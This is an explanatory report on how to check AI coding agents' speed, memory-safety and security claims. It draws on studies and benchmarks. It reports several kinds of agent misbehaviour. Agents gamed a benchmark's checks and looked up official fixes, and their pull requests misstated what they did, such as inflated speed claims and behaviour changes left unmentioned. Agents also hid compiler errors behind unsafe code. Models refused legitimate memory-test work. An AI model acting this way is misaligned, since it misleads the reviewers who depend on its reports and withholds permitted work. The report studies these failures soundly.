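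Suppose an agent matches the developers on 497 tasks and gets 0.001 on the last one. Its score is 498 / (497 + 1,000), or about 0.33, so a single failure lowers a perfect score by two thirds. Something similar happened to Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the developers' patch on 258 of the 498 tasks but scored 0.155. When Chen and colleagues limited how much any one task could lower the score, Claude's rose to 0.952, and it moved from third place to first. A severe penalty for the worst cases can be reasonable, but a score of 0.155 does not mean that the model is about 16% as good as an expert.

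Chen and colleagues also took the best result on each task from ten published submissions. At least one submission matched or beat the developers on 384 of the 450 tasks that were still valid in GSO and SWE-fficiency. On all but one of the 450, at least one correct patch was faster than the old code. A team that runs one agent once will do worse than the best of ten. But speed is easier to measure than most qualities of code, so a team can have several agents attempt the same optimization and keep the fastest patch that passes its checks.

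These benchmarks often show the agent which code or operation to speed up, so they leave out much of the hard work of finding what is slow. If an export page is slow, for example, someone first has to find out whether the database, the formatting or the download is causing the delay.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 programs that had been made slow on purpose, and the agents had to find the slow parts themselves. Seven combinations of model and agent software achieved average speed-ups of about 3 to 10 times, and none produced the fastest version of more than four programs. Such gains will be harder to get in ordinary software, because its developers didn't plant inefficiencies in it.

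The software around the model made a large difference on some tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 made a text-processing program 23 times faster when working in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, but only 4% faster in Claude Code. On an image-processing program, it did better in Claude Code, with a speed-up of 10.7 times compared with 4.3 times in OpenCode. Each figure comes from one run, so another run might have given a different result.

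Some of the largest initial gains were not real optimizations. In one case, the agent studied how the benchmark checked the program and fitted the code to those checks. Cui and colleagues found this by reading the agents' logs, discarded such results and repeated the tests under stricter rules. The same thing can happen in a company if the agent knows which file the team will use for timing, so the final measurement needs data the agent hasn't seen.

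Two practices may help agents make programs faster. The first is to hand the work to a new session. Cui and colleagues had agents summarize what they had tried, then gave the summary and the changed code to a new session. The new session made the program faster still in all eight trials, by 2% to 148%, although the trials covered only two programs. The second is to have the agent benchmark its own fixes. Qi and colleagues cite a study by Garg and colleagues in which an agent's success rate on 81 performance bugs rose from 3% to 20% when it did this.

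### Whether the claimed speed-ups hold

In everyday work, the main evidence that an agent has made code faster is often the agent's own description. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, submitted up to June 2026. Projects had merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's, although both groups used much the same techniques.

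About four in five pull requests from both agents and humans included some support for their performance claims. At first, agents mostly reasoned from the code that it should be faster. Benchmarks were the main evidence for 32% of the agents' supported claims in the second quarter of 2025 and 60% a year later, about the same as for humans.

But the evidence was often thin. About half of the supported claims in each group contained no performance figure. Caching, which stores results for reuse, normally uses extra memory. Only 17 of the 96 pull requests that reported a speed gain from caching or a similar technique also reported an increase in memory use. Peng and colleagues did not run the code, so they would have counted an invented benchmark as evidence.

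Qi and colleagues ran some of the agents' code. They studied 1,262 fixes from the AIDev dataset, made by six agents in 582 projects up to October 2025. Projects had merged 57% of the 1,105 fixes that were no longer open. Only 11% of all the fixes included a performance test or benchmark, and projects accepted these no more often than the others.

Whether a performance fix was merged reflected the project's record of accepting agents' pull requests more than the speed of the code. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected pull requests.

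A plausible fix can be merged even though it does nothing. Codex changed wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, to store the frequencies for a picture of the sound instead of recalculating them whenever the user zoomed in. The new code checked whether the stored frequencies belonged to the current audio, but it never recorded which audio they came from, so the check always failed and the program recalculated the frequencies as before. The project's owner had merged the 19-line change within four minutes.

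The researchers reran two groups of fixes:

| Fixes | Number rerun | Met the standard | Partly met it | Did not meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, with a reported measurement | 23 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| Merged, with a change to the tests | 30 | 18 | 3 | 9 |

Rejected and merged fixes had to meet different standards. A rejected fix had to achieve at least half of the claimed improvement. A merged fix had to be at least 5% faster on a large amount of data, by more than chance could explain, and reach any claimed figure.

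Of the 13 rejected fixes that failed, six made the program slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one did not contain the change it described. One fix was supposed to make a function in the build tool Rsbuild two to seven times faster, but the function took two and a half times as long on 1,000 file paths. In an add-on for the 3D program Blender, the agent's "before" and "after" measurements came from the same version of the code.

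Of the nine merged fixes that failed, three were slower and six showed no gain of at least 5%. Their tests would not have revealed these failures. In 28 cases, the tests that came with the merged fixes could also run on the old code, and in 17 of those they passed.

More seriously, 14 of the 30 merged fixes changed the program's behavior on inputs that their tests did not cover, with no mention of this in the description. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on input that the function was meant to handle. For example, a faster search in java-util, a Java library, missed a key if a program had added the keys in descending order. A rate limiter, which blocks users who send too many requests, let a blocked user back in once more than 1,024 users were active.

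The samples are small: if nine of 30 randomly chosen fixes fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The researchers also picked merged fixes that they could build and time without a network or database, rather than choosing them at random. This favored small changes, whose gains disappear easily. For the rejected fixes, they ran each version only three times, and in 16 of the 23 cases an AI agent had created the data used for the measurement.

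The table's two rows use different samples and standards, so they also can't show that maintainers are good at recognizing real speed-ups. The agents are more than a year old, too. Still, even a failure rate near the bottom of that range would justify running the code before merging it.

### How to test a speed-up claim

Counting database queries is a good way to start, because counts don't fluctuate as running times do. Most database libraries can log every query. A page that sends 11 queries for 10 customers and 101 for 100 has an N+1 problem, while one that sends two in both cases does not. Reviewers can also count file reads and calls to outside services.

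The reviewer should time the code on a realistic amount of data, ideally a copy of the largest customer's records with the personal details removed, and on smaller amounts as well. Qi and colleagues timed the merged fixes at three sizes, and eight of the 30 were slower than the old code at one of them. The faulty search in java-util was 9% slower than the old one with four keys and 4.8 times as fast with 600. Testing several sizes also shows how the running time grows with the data. If ten times the data takes about 100 times as long, the code probably contains a loop inside a loop.

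The old and new versions should run on the same machine, with the same data and settings. The reviewer can discard the first run of each, which often includes one-time work such as loading files, and then alternate between them in the order old, new, new, old. That way, a computer that gradually heats up or slows down affects both about equally. Qi and colleagues ran each version of the merged fixes 12 times at each size and compared the medians. For the export page, the results might look like this:

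| Version | Median | Range over 12 runs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 4.0 s | 3.8 to 4.3 s | |
| First attempt | 3.9 s | 3.7 to 4.2 s | No clear gain |
| Second attempt | 2.1 s | 2.0 to 2.3 s | Clearly faster |

A reviewer who ran the first attempt once might have compared 4.3 seconds with 3.7 and reported a gain of 14%.

The measurement should cover the whole operation the user waits for. If formatting takes 5% of an export's time, making formatting ten times faster shortens the export by only 4.5%. An agent can also postpone work without removing it. In one pull request, Copilot delayed loading some large packages, which cut the program's loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer rejected the change because every session would need the packages anyway.

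Next, the reviewer should check that both versions produce the same output, including row order. This comparison also needs the full amount of data. In PerfArena's planet simulation, two programs by Grok 4.6 started Jupiter in the wrong position. They passed the correctness check, which used a short simulation, but after 15 million steps the error exceeded the limit. The reviewer should also vary the data, for example by adding records in reverse order or including duplicates. If the new code has a cache, changing a customer's record and requesting the page again will show whether the old record still appears.

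A faster version may use more memory, so the reviewer should record the peak memory of both versions. A cache without a size limit needs a separate check. Extra code is also a drawback. To handle repeated calls in GitButler, Copilot added 175 lines to create and use a new cache, and the maintainer closed the pull request because the project already had a cache. It is usually right to reject a change that brings no measurable gain, even if the idea sounds sensible.

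Once the gain is confirmed, an automatic test can protect it, but only if its limit is tight enough. In another Rsbuild pull request, Copilot added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken 0.04 milliseconds even before the change. The code could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed. For the page with 200 customers, a limit of three database queries would work better than a time limit because the result doesn't depend on the computer's speed. The old code, which made 201 queries, should fail this test.

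## Checking how the program handles memory

A program that is correct and fast in every test can still crash after a week because it never releases the memory it uses. It can also read memory it has already released, which makes the result unpredictable. Ordinary tests rarely reveal either fault because they run for seconds and compare only the output.

### How programs obtain and release memory

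A running program asks for blocks of memory to hold its data, and should release each block when it no longer needs it. In C, the programmer writes both steps. Calling `malloc(2000)` returns the address of a block of 2,000 bytes, and calling `free` with that address releases the block for other uses. The program keeps the address in a variable called a pointer. C doesn't check that the block behind a pointer still exists or how long it is, so several things can go wrong:

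| Fault | What happens | Example on the export page |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | The program never releases a block it has finished with | When an export fails, the error handling skips the release |
| Use after release | The program uses a block that may already hold other data | The download reads an export that a cleanup task has released |
| Double release | The program releases the same block twice, which can corrupt its records of free memory | The error handling and the normal cleanup both release the export |
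| Access out of bounds | The program reads or writes beyond the end of a block | An 80-character name goes into a block for 64 characters |
| Overflow in a size calculation | The size is too large for the type of number that holds it, so the block is too small | The page adds a very large image to a PDF |

In the last case, suppose the image measures 40,000 by 30,000 pixels and each pixel takes 4 bytes. The image needs 4.8 billion bytes, but an unsigned 32-bit number can't exceed about 4.29 billion, so the result wraps around to about 505 million. The program allocates roughly a tenth of the memory it needs and then writes far past the end of the block.

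C++ adds lists and pointers that release their memory automatically, but a program can still keep the address of memory that has been released. Java, Python and JavaScript have a garbage collector, which releases data that the program can no longer reach. These languages also check every access to a list, so an access out of bounds can't silently return unrelated data. In Rust, each value has one owner, and its memory is released when the owner goes out of scope. The compiler rejects a program in which a reference could outlast the value it refers to. These protections matter because memory errors account for a large proportion of the security bugs in systems written in C (Byrnes, 2026, *CNnotator*).

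### A list that moves

Here an agent working in C++ keeps a reference to the first order in a list, adds another order and prints the first one's total:

```cpp
std::vector<Order> orders = load_orders();
Order& first = orders[0];
orders.push_back(new_order);
std::cout << first.total;
```

A `vector` stores its items side by side in one block of memory, and `first` refers to a place in that block. If the block is full, `push_back` allocates a larger one, moves the orders there and frees the old block. `first` still refers to the old place, so the last line reads freed memory.

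Many C++ libraries double the size of the block whenever it fills up. If `load_orders` adds the orders one at a time, the block has room for 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 orders. With five orders, the block has three free places, so nothing moves when the program adds another, and the program works. With eight, the block is full, so adding another order moves the list. A test with five or ten orders would pass, and even a test with eight might pass, because the released memory may still hold the old total. Looking up `orders[0]` again after adding the new order fixes the bug. Rust's compiler would reject the equivalent program.

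The same fault occurs in professional software. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, crashed because a table of network streams grew while other code still held pointers into it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists this bug and a dozen other memory leaks and crashes that the team fixed in one release.

### Running out of memory in Python or Java

A garbage collector can't release data that the program can still reach, even if the program will never use it again. This Python cache never discards anything:

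```python
cache = {}

def get_summary(order_id):
    if order_id not in cache:
        cache[order_id] = build_summary(order_id)
    return cache[order_id]
```

If a cache with no size limit gains 50 entries of 2 KB every second, it grows by 100 KB a second, or about 8.6 GB a day. A server with 16 GB of memory will run out on the second day. A ten-minute test adds only 60 MB, which hardly anyone would notice. With a limit of 10,000 entries, the cache would stay at about 20 MB. Agents often add caches to make programs faster, but Peng and colleagues found that the agents' pull requests seldom mention the extra memory.

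Files, network connections and database connections cause a similar problem, because a garbage collector may close them late or not at all. If a page leaves its connection open after every error and the database accepts 20 connections, nobody can connect after the twentieth error. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports unclosed resources in Java code from several models, including 54 cases for Claude Sonnet 4, 50 for Llama 3.2 90B and 25 for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three. Such leaks typically don't make a test fail, according to *Repairing Leaks in Resource Wrappers* (2025).

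There is little evidence about memory leaks in agents' pull requests. The large studies of those pull requests count reverts, later fixes or static analysis warnings, and a slow leak may not show up in any of the three.

### What static analysis misses in C++

Static analysis also misses many errors that appear when a C++ program runs. In *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues compared 8,918 C++ solutions for 851 programming contest tasks. People wrote 1,695 of them, and three fairly small models from 2024 and early 2025 wrote the rest: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B.

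Besides running the contest tests, the researchers checked the programs in three ways. Two static analysis tools analyzed the code without running it. Sanitizers, which add checks to a program, reported memory and arithmetic errors while the tests ran. A bounded model checker turned each program into logical formulas and searched for inputs that would cause an error, following each loop for at most ten rounds.

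| Check | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis with cppcheck | 34% to 46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| Static analysis with clang-tidy | 28% to 34% | 59% |
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Model checker, where it reached a verdict | 56.9% | 60.1% |

The AI programs looked at least as safe as the human ones in static analysis, but the sanitizers flagged them 3.6 times as often. The AI programs also failed more tests, but after adjusting for that, their odds of a sanitizer report were still 2.15 times the human odds (plausible range 1.52 to 3.03). *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) used only static analysis on C and C++ code from ten older models, including GPT-3.5, so its warnings are weak evidence of how often such code fails when it runs.

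More than half of the flagged AI programs had an arithmetic overflow, so the 9.3% isn't a rate of memory faults. An overflow produces a wrong number, which causes a memory fault only if the program uses it as a size or position. Reads or writes past a heap block (memory that a program requests while running) occurred in 2.4% of the AI programs and 0.2% of the human ones. Another category of out-of-bounds reads was more common in the human programs (1.2% against 0.8%). Using memory after releasing it was equally rare in both, probably because short contest programs seldom release memory before they end.

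The most useful comparison for a reviewer covers only programs that passed all their tests, since few people would accept the others. Among these, the sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 AI programs (1.8%) and 27 of 748 human ones (3.6%), so the AI code was no worse. However, only 19% of the AI programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human ones, and the AI programs that passed may have solved easier tasks.

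The sanitizers and the model checker mostly flagged different programs. Of the programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker 1,280, but only 120 programs appeared in both groups. The model checker tries inputs that the task rules out, such as a negative number of items, so many of its reports don't matter in practice. It also misses errors that appear only after many rounds of a loop, such as a counter overflow that a sanitizer caught in one program after more than two billion rounds. The model checker reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs, so sanitizers are the better place to start.

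### Memory errors that survive feedback

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models wrote them in C, C++, Java and Rust, again for contest problems. Because the sample contains only failed programs, it shows which errors are common among failures, but not how often the models' code fails.

| Language | Crashes from access out of bounds | Crashes from running out of memory |
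|---|---|---|
| C | about half | about a third |
| C++ | 60% | about 10% |
| Java | 46% | about 2% |
| Rust | 28% | under 1% |

The true gap between languages may be larger. Java and Rust programs stop at every out-of-bounds access, but a C program may keep running with whatever data it finds, and the sample includes only programs that crash. However, the language model that sorted the errors tended to label unexplained memory crashes as out-of-bounds accesses, which may make the first column too high for C and C++.

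Another 17% of the compilation errors in Rust were violations of its rules on ownership and references. Some of these programs would have had a memory fault in C++, but the Rust compiler rejected them before they could run.

After a failure, the models received the error and had up to two more attempts. For most kinds of crash, roughly two thirds of the programs still crashed or no longer compiled. Only about 5% of the programs that had run out of memory eventually passed all their tests, compared with 12% of those that had lacked an import. Adding an import takes one line, but a program that runs out of memory may need a different method.

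All seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small open models, date from 2024 or 2025. The newest, gpt-oss-120b, did much better than the rest. On the same Java problems, its code crashed 132 times, compared with 345 for GPT-4.1 mini and 924 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Code from late-2026 models probably crashes even less often, and a coding agent can test and repair its work far more than twice.

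### Unsafe blocks in Rust

Rust's memory safety guarantees hold only if the code in blocks marked `unsafe` is correct. In these blocks, a program can follow raw pointers and call C functions, and the compiler doesn't check that it does so correctly. A Rust program needs such blocks to use a C library, but they are also a quick way to compile code that the compiler would otherwise reject.

*AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how models do this when they translate C into Rust. In its example, a program reads words in a loop and stores references to them in a list. Rust frees each word at the end of its loop iteration, so the compiler rejects the program. The right fix is to store the words themselves, but models tend to make irrelevant edits and then put the code in an `unsafe` block or call `Box::leak`, which deliberately keeps the memory allocated. `Box::leak` needs no `unsafe`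 block because Rust doesn't treat a leak as a safety violation.

The experiments used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. When it received repair advice matched to each type of error, only 1.2% of the translated files contained unsafe code, so the shortcut may be fairly easy to discourage, at least in small programs.

In a much larger example with a newer model, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 in May 2026 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this isn't an independent test. By July, the Rust version had about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering about 4% of its lines. Most were probably not attempts to silence the compiler, because 78% of the `unsafe` blocks were a single line, such as a call to a C library, and the translation was designed to keep the old structure.

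Still, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI produced a week after the merge, estimates that about 9,300 of 13,365 unsafe blocks could become safe code. The audit also flagged functions that were marked safe but could cause memory errors. These are especially dangerous because the code that calls them contains no `unsafe` to warn a reader. Prisma, a company that tested the new version on its own hosting service, also concluded that the unsafe code needs auditing.

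Rust code can compile and still mishandle memory, as a bug that Sumner describes shows. The code passed a pipe, a channel for data, to a C library to close. The library closes pipes a moment later, but Rust released this pipe's memory immediately, so the library would have used the released memory and then released it again. A second Claude session caught the bug because it had been told to assume that the change was wrong.

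*Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for a current model. Agents running mainly Claude Opus 5.5 wrote Rust interfaces to parts of two C libraries, libgit2 and FFmpeg, totaling about 36,000 lines without tests. The tests ran about 99% of those lines, and the agents also used sanitizers.

Reviewing agents nevertheless found 21 defects that could cause undefined behavior, where the language no longer guarantees what the program does. Seven accessed memory out of bounds, four used memory after it was released, and one released the same memory twice. Six others were arithmetic overflows in FFmpeg's existing C code. Each finding came with a program that triggered it, but the reviewers may have missed other defects.

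Interfaces written by people have such defects too. The same kind of review found 25 in git2-rs, an established Rust interface to libgit2, after covering 19 of its 64 source files. That project doesn't run sanitizers, so the difference in testing may matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the code.

There is much less evidence on C and C++ code from the newest models. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) gives agents 105 C and C++ tasks based on real memory flaws. The best of the agents and models tested produced code that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). This figure doesn't prove the survey's conclusion that the agents were wrong about security more often than right, because some of the other 76.2% may have been secure code that didn't work.

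### The checks

For C, C++ and unsafe Rust, the reviewer should first run the existing tests with sanitizers. Each tool looks for different errors:

| Tool | What it reports |
|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | Use after release, double release and access out of bounds |
| LeakSanitizer, part of AddressSanitizer | Memory that the program never released |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Arithmetic overflow and other operations that C leaves undefined |
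| MemorySanitizer | Reading memory before anything has been stored in it |
| ThreadSanitizer | Simultaneous, uncoordinated use of the same data |
| Miri | Violations of Rust's rules, including in unsafe blocks |

AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can run together and are the best first choice. ThreadSanitizer needs a separate build. MemorySanitizer gives false alarms unless every library was also built with it, and Miri can't run the C code that a Rust program calls.

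Sanitizers report only errors that occur during the run. In the C++ example, AddressSanitizer would stop the program at the last line with eight orders but find nothing with five. Fuzzing helps by running the program on a very large number of generated inputs. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects since 2016, according to *CyberGym* (2025). Fuzzing is most useful for code that reads data from outside, such as uploaded files. Bun's team ran its parsers, which interpret code and other structured text, 100 billion times, and this led to about 15 pull requests.

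To find leaks in any language, the reviewer can repeat an operation thousands of times and record the memory in use. Sumner did this with Bun's function for bundling a project's files:

| Builds | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,914 MB | 526 MB |
| 1,000 | 3,506 MB | 586 MB |
| 1,500 | 5,097 MB | 608 MB |
| 2,000 | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |

The old version's memory use grew by about 3 MB with every build. The new version's also grew at first, which is normal, but then leveled off. A single reading after 500 builds could not have shown whether memory use would keep growing in either version.

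The test requests should vary. If the reviewer asks for the same order 10,000 times, the Python cache above will hold only one entry and look harmless. Some requests should also fail on purpose, because programmers and models can easily omit the code that releases resources after an error. The number of open files and database connections should return to its starting level after the test.

In Rust, the reviewer should search the change for `unsafe` and `Box::leak`. Each unsafe block needs a comment explaining why the operation is valid, and the reviewer should check that explanation against the C code it depends on. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) gives an example from ssh2, a Rust interface to a C library for secure connections. One of its functions returns text, and calling the function again releases the memory holding that text. A program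 that uses the first result after a second call will read released memory, even if it contains no unsafe code of its own.

Agents can help with this inspection. Momeu and Sen had two models audit an interface 24 times, and a third model marked only one of the 838 findings as false. But 15 of the 51 distinct defects that weren't already public turned up in only one audit, so it's better to run several.

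The reviewer should also ask for a small program that triggers each defect. Without instructions on how to report its findings, Claude Opus 5.5 included a sanitizer report with only 3 of 99 findings. Some models may refuse the work. Momeu and colleagues stopped using GPT models because the models' safety restrictions kept interrupting agents that wrote tests for memory errors.

In a project that uses no C library, a new unsafe block is usually unnecessary. The reviewer can ask the agent to rewrite the code without it, and then check that the agent hasn't used `Box::leak` instead.

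## Checking for security flaws

A program can return correct results quickly, with steady memory use, and still let one customer download another customer's invoices. Memory faults cause some vulnerabilities, but many security flaws in web applications come from using input without validating it or failing to check what each user is allowed to access.

### Why working code can be insecure

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let customers download their finished exports. The agent writes this for a Python web server:

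```python
@app.get("/exports/<int:export_id>")
@login_required
def download(export_id):
    export = Export.query.get_or_404(export_id)
    return send_file(export.path)
```

The code checks that the user has logged in, but not that they own the exported file they request. Customers who click their own links get the right file, but a customer whose link ends in 5012 can change the number to 5013 and get somebody else's.

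The developer described what customers should be able to do but didn't mention any restrictions. Most requests omit them, since few people think about an attacker when they ask for a download button. The agent then has to guess who should have access. Limiting downloads to the owner seems obvious here, but in another company all the staff in a department might share their exports.

Ordinary tests don't reveal the flaw either. To find it, a test would have to log in as a second customer, request the first customer's file and check that the request is refused.

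Other flaws are hard for reviewers to see because they are spread across several functions, each of which looks fine on its own. For example, one function accepts text from a user, another stores it, and a third later uses it unsafely.

### Two flaws in a few lines

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, occurs when a web page treats a user's text as part of its own code. This page takes a name from its web address and displays it:

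```javascript
const name = new URLSearchParams(location.search).get("name");
heading.innerHTML = "Orders for " + name;
```

`innerHTML` makes the browser interpret text as page code. If a shop's page uses it to display a name taken from a link, an attacker can put a script in the name and send the link to a customer. When the customer opens it, the browser runs the script as if it came from the shop, and the script can read or change whatever the customer can. The usual fix is to replace `innerHTML` with `textContent`, which displays the text as written. Because `textContent` is safe for any text, the model can make this fix without tracing where the name came from.

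Log injection lets a user forge entries in a program's log, the record that administrators read after something goes wrong:

```python
def record_download(user, filename):
    log.info("Download by " + user + ": " + filename)
```

If a user can choose a file name that contains a line break, the rest of the name appears on a new line. That line could read "Download by admin: payroll.csv", even though the administrator downloaded nothing. The function is harmless if the server creates all the file names. To find out where the names come from, a reviewer has to trace `filename` back through the functions that call this one, and perhaps through a database.

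Here too, the function itself could prevent the flaw by removing line breaks from everything it logs or by writing entries in a format that encodes them. But programmers seldom do this for every log message, so a model that imitates ordinary code will leave it out unless it detects that the text comes from a user.

### Veracode's test series

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has given models the same kind of test since 2025. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws. The flaws are XSS, log injection, SQL injection (in which a user's text changes a database command) and weak cryptography (such as outdated encryption).

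In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do. A safe and an unsafe version would both work, and the prompt contains no security instruction. Veracode's own static analysis tool then checks the code for the flaw being tested. The security pass rate is the share of tasks in which the code lacks that flaw.

| Round | Reported average | SQL injection | Weak cryptography | XSS | Log injection | Mean of the four flaws |
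|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 13.5% | 12% | 47.9% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 82% | 86% | 15% | 13% | 49.0% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 83% | 87% | 15% | 12% | 49.3% |
| October 2026 | 62% | 83.7% | 87.4% | 18% | 12.6% | 50.4% |

The 2025 rates by flaw come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, and the July and October 2026 rates come from Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026). In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol scored highest of the 18 tested models, at 73% each, and the weakest scored between 44% and 50%. Java had the lowest score of any language, at 31%, compared with 57% to 64% for the others. Veracode suspects that models learned from old Java code written before modern defenses, but it has not tested this.

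Veracode presented October's 62% as the first meaningful gain since the series began. Vonk points out that this average doesn't fit the four rates by flaw. With equal numbers of tasks for each flaw, the average should be 50.4%. Even if the models had passed every task on the two easier flaws, SQL injection and cryptography, it would still be only 57.7%. The October post doesn't give the number of tasks for each flaw, so the mix of tasks may have changed. The rates by flaw may also include older models that the average leaves out.

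A smaller mismatch dates from the first round, when there were no older models to include. Between July and October 2026, the mean of the four rates rose by about one point, while the reported average rose by six. The rates probably did improve, but a team shouldn't plan around a six-point gain.

The selection of tested models also changed. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models in July, six of which scored between 50% and 53%. A different selection could raise the average even if no company had improved its models.

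The best score rose by only one point in a year, from 72% to 73%, which is less than one task out of 80. In its October press release, Veracode (2026) described 73% as beating a previous high of 68%, GPT-5.5's score in July. But a year earlier, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5.

The choice of model still matters. If the tasks have equal weight, a model that passes every task on SQL injection and cryptography but no others scores 50%. A model that scores 73% must therefore pass at least 46% of the tasks on the two harder flaws, so the leading models would have to be much better at these than the rates of 18% and 12.6% suggest. Size and specialization have been poor guides to how secure a model's code is. In July, models built for coding were no safer than general ones, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), and large models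 averaged only two points more than small ones. By October, that gap had grown to four points.

Reasoning before answering seems to help more. In the October 2025 round, the version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 52%, 18 points below the standard one.

The low pass rate for log injection may partly reflect the test. Veracode attributes it to the models' difficulty in following data through an application, but each task requires only one function. If the scanner assumes that all text passed to the function is dangerous, it will fail code even when the caller has already removed the line breaks, and the model may have had no way to know whether the caller had done so. Veracode also benefits if people distrust AI code. According to Vonk, the October post concludes that a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner is safer than a top model without one. This could be true, but the claim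 also helps Veracode sell its scanner.

### Security tests in whole projects

Agents usually do much larger tasks than writing a function from a comment. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study that includes larger tasks. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organization, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The benchmarks are CyberSecEval, which consists of short pieces of code, and SusVibes, which places the model in open-source projects that once had a vulnerability.

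The models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time, up from 44% to 61% for earlier models. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* instead gives 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, which would make the share of all answers slightly lower, between about 20% and 34%.

Checkmarx, which sells security software, commissioned and paid for the study, but Kabanov's organization chose the benchmarks and models and controlled the analysis. Although Checkmarx chose to fund research on this question, it couldn't have designed the tasks to make AI code look bad, because the benchmarks already existed.

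Independent results on SusVibes are even lower. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 solved 11.8% of 186 tasks both correctly and securely. Of the solutions that worked, 79.3% were insecure. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026) reports newer combinations on an extended version with 200 tasks:

| Agent and model | Working | Secure |
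|---|---|---|
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 13.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.3 | 48.0% | 12.8% |

The combination that produced the most working code here also produced the least secure code. The same was true of the model with the most correct code in one of Kabanov's tests. Endor Labs, another security vendor, found that some agents had looked up the official fix in the project's history. It added a program to detect this and correct the scores, which may be one reason its scores are low.

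#### The October 2026 benchmark

The most thorough test of agents is *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, by Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026). They took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages, removed the code around each one, and had agents rewrite it from a description of what it should do. Each vulnerability became three tasks: replacing one or more functions (155 lines on average), whole files (1,782 lines), and a larger part of the project (4,120 lines).

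Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded. The researchers had confirmed that the attack worked on the original code and failed on the repaired code. The result of an attack is much stronger evidence than a scanner's warning, because it shows what the running program does rather than how its code looks.

The six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 produced code that was both working and secure most often, in 25.1% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 24.7%. The lowest agent did so in 16.4%. The best agent avoided only about 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three tasks, so an agent that avoids a vulnerability in one function may still introduce it when writing a whole file.

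The results varied a lot by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Working and secure, all six agents | What the code must do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory faults | 34.3% | Stay within a block of memory |
| File paths | 24.3% | Keep uploads and downloads inside their folder |
| Injection | 23.9% | Keep a user's text out of commands and page code |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 19.0% | Refuse data that creates unexpected objects |
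| Access control | 18.3% | Decide who may see or change something |
| Input validation | 14.6% | Decide which inputs to reject |
| Requests to internal servers | 2.4% | Refuse addresses that users shouldn't reach |
| Information exposure | 0.7% | Decide which data to withhold |

The last row represents one success in 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues argue that agents add the checks that any careful programmer would, such as checking the length of a list, but rarely work out a policy that nobody has stated. On the download page, for example, an agent may check that the export exists, because the program would otherwise crash, but not check who owns it.

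Insecure code can look well tested. The agent Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java feature that imports settings from a file in YAML, a common text format. It wrote 207 lines and ran 33 checks of its own, which led it to find and fix a problem with damaged files. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It used the YAML library's default loader, which could create any type of object named in an uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader instead.

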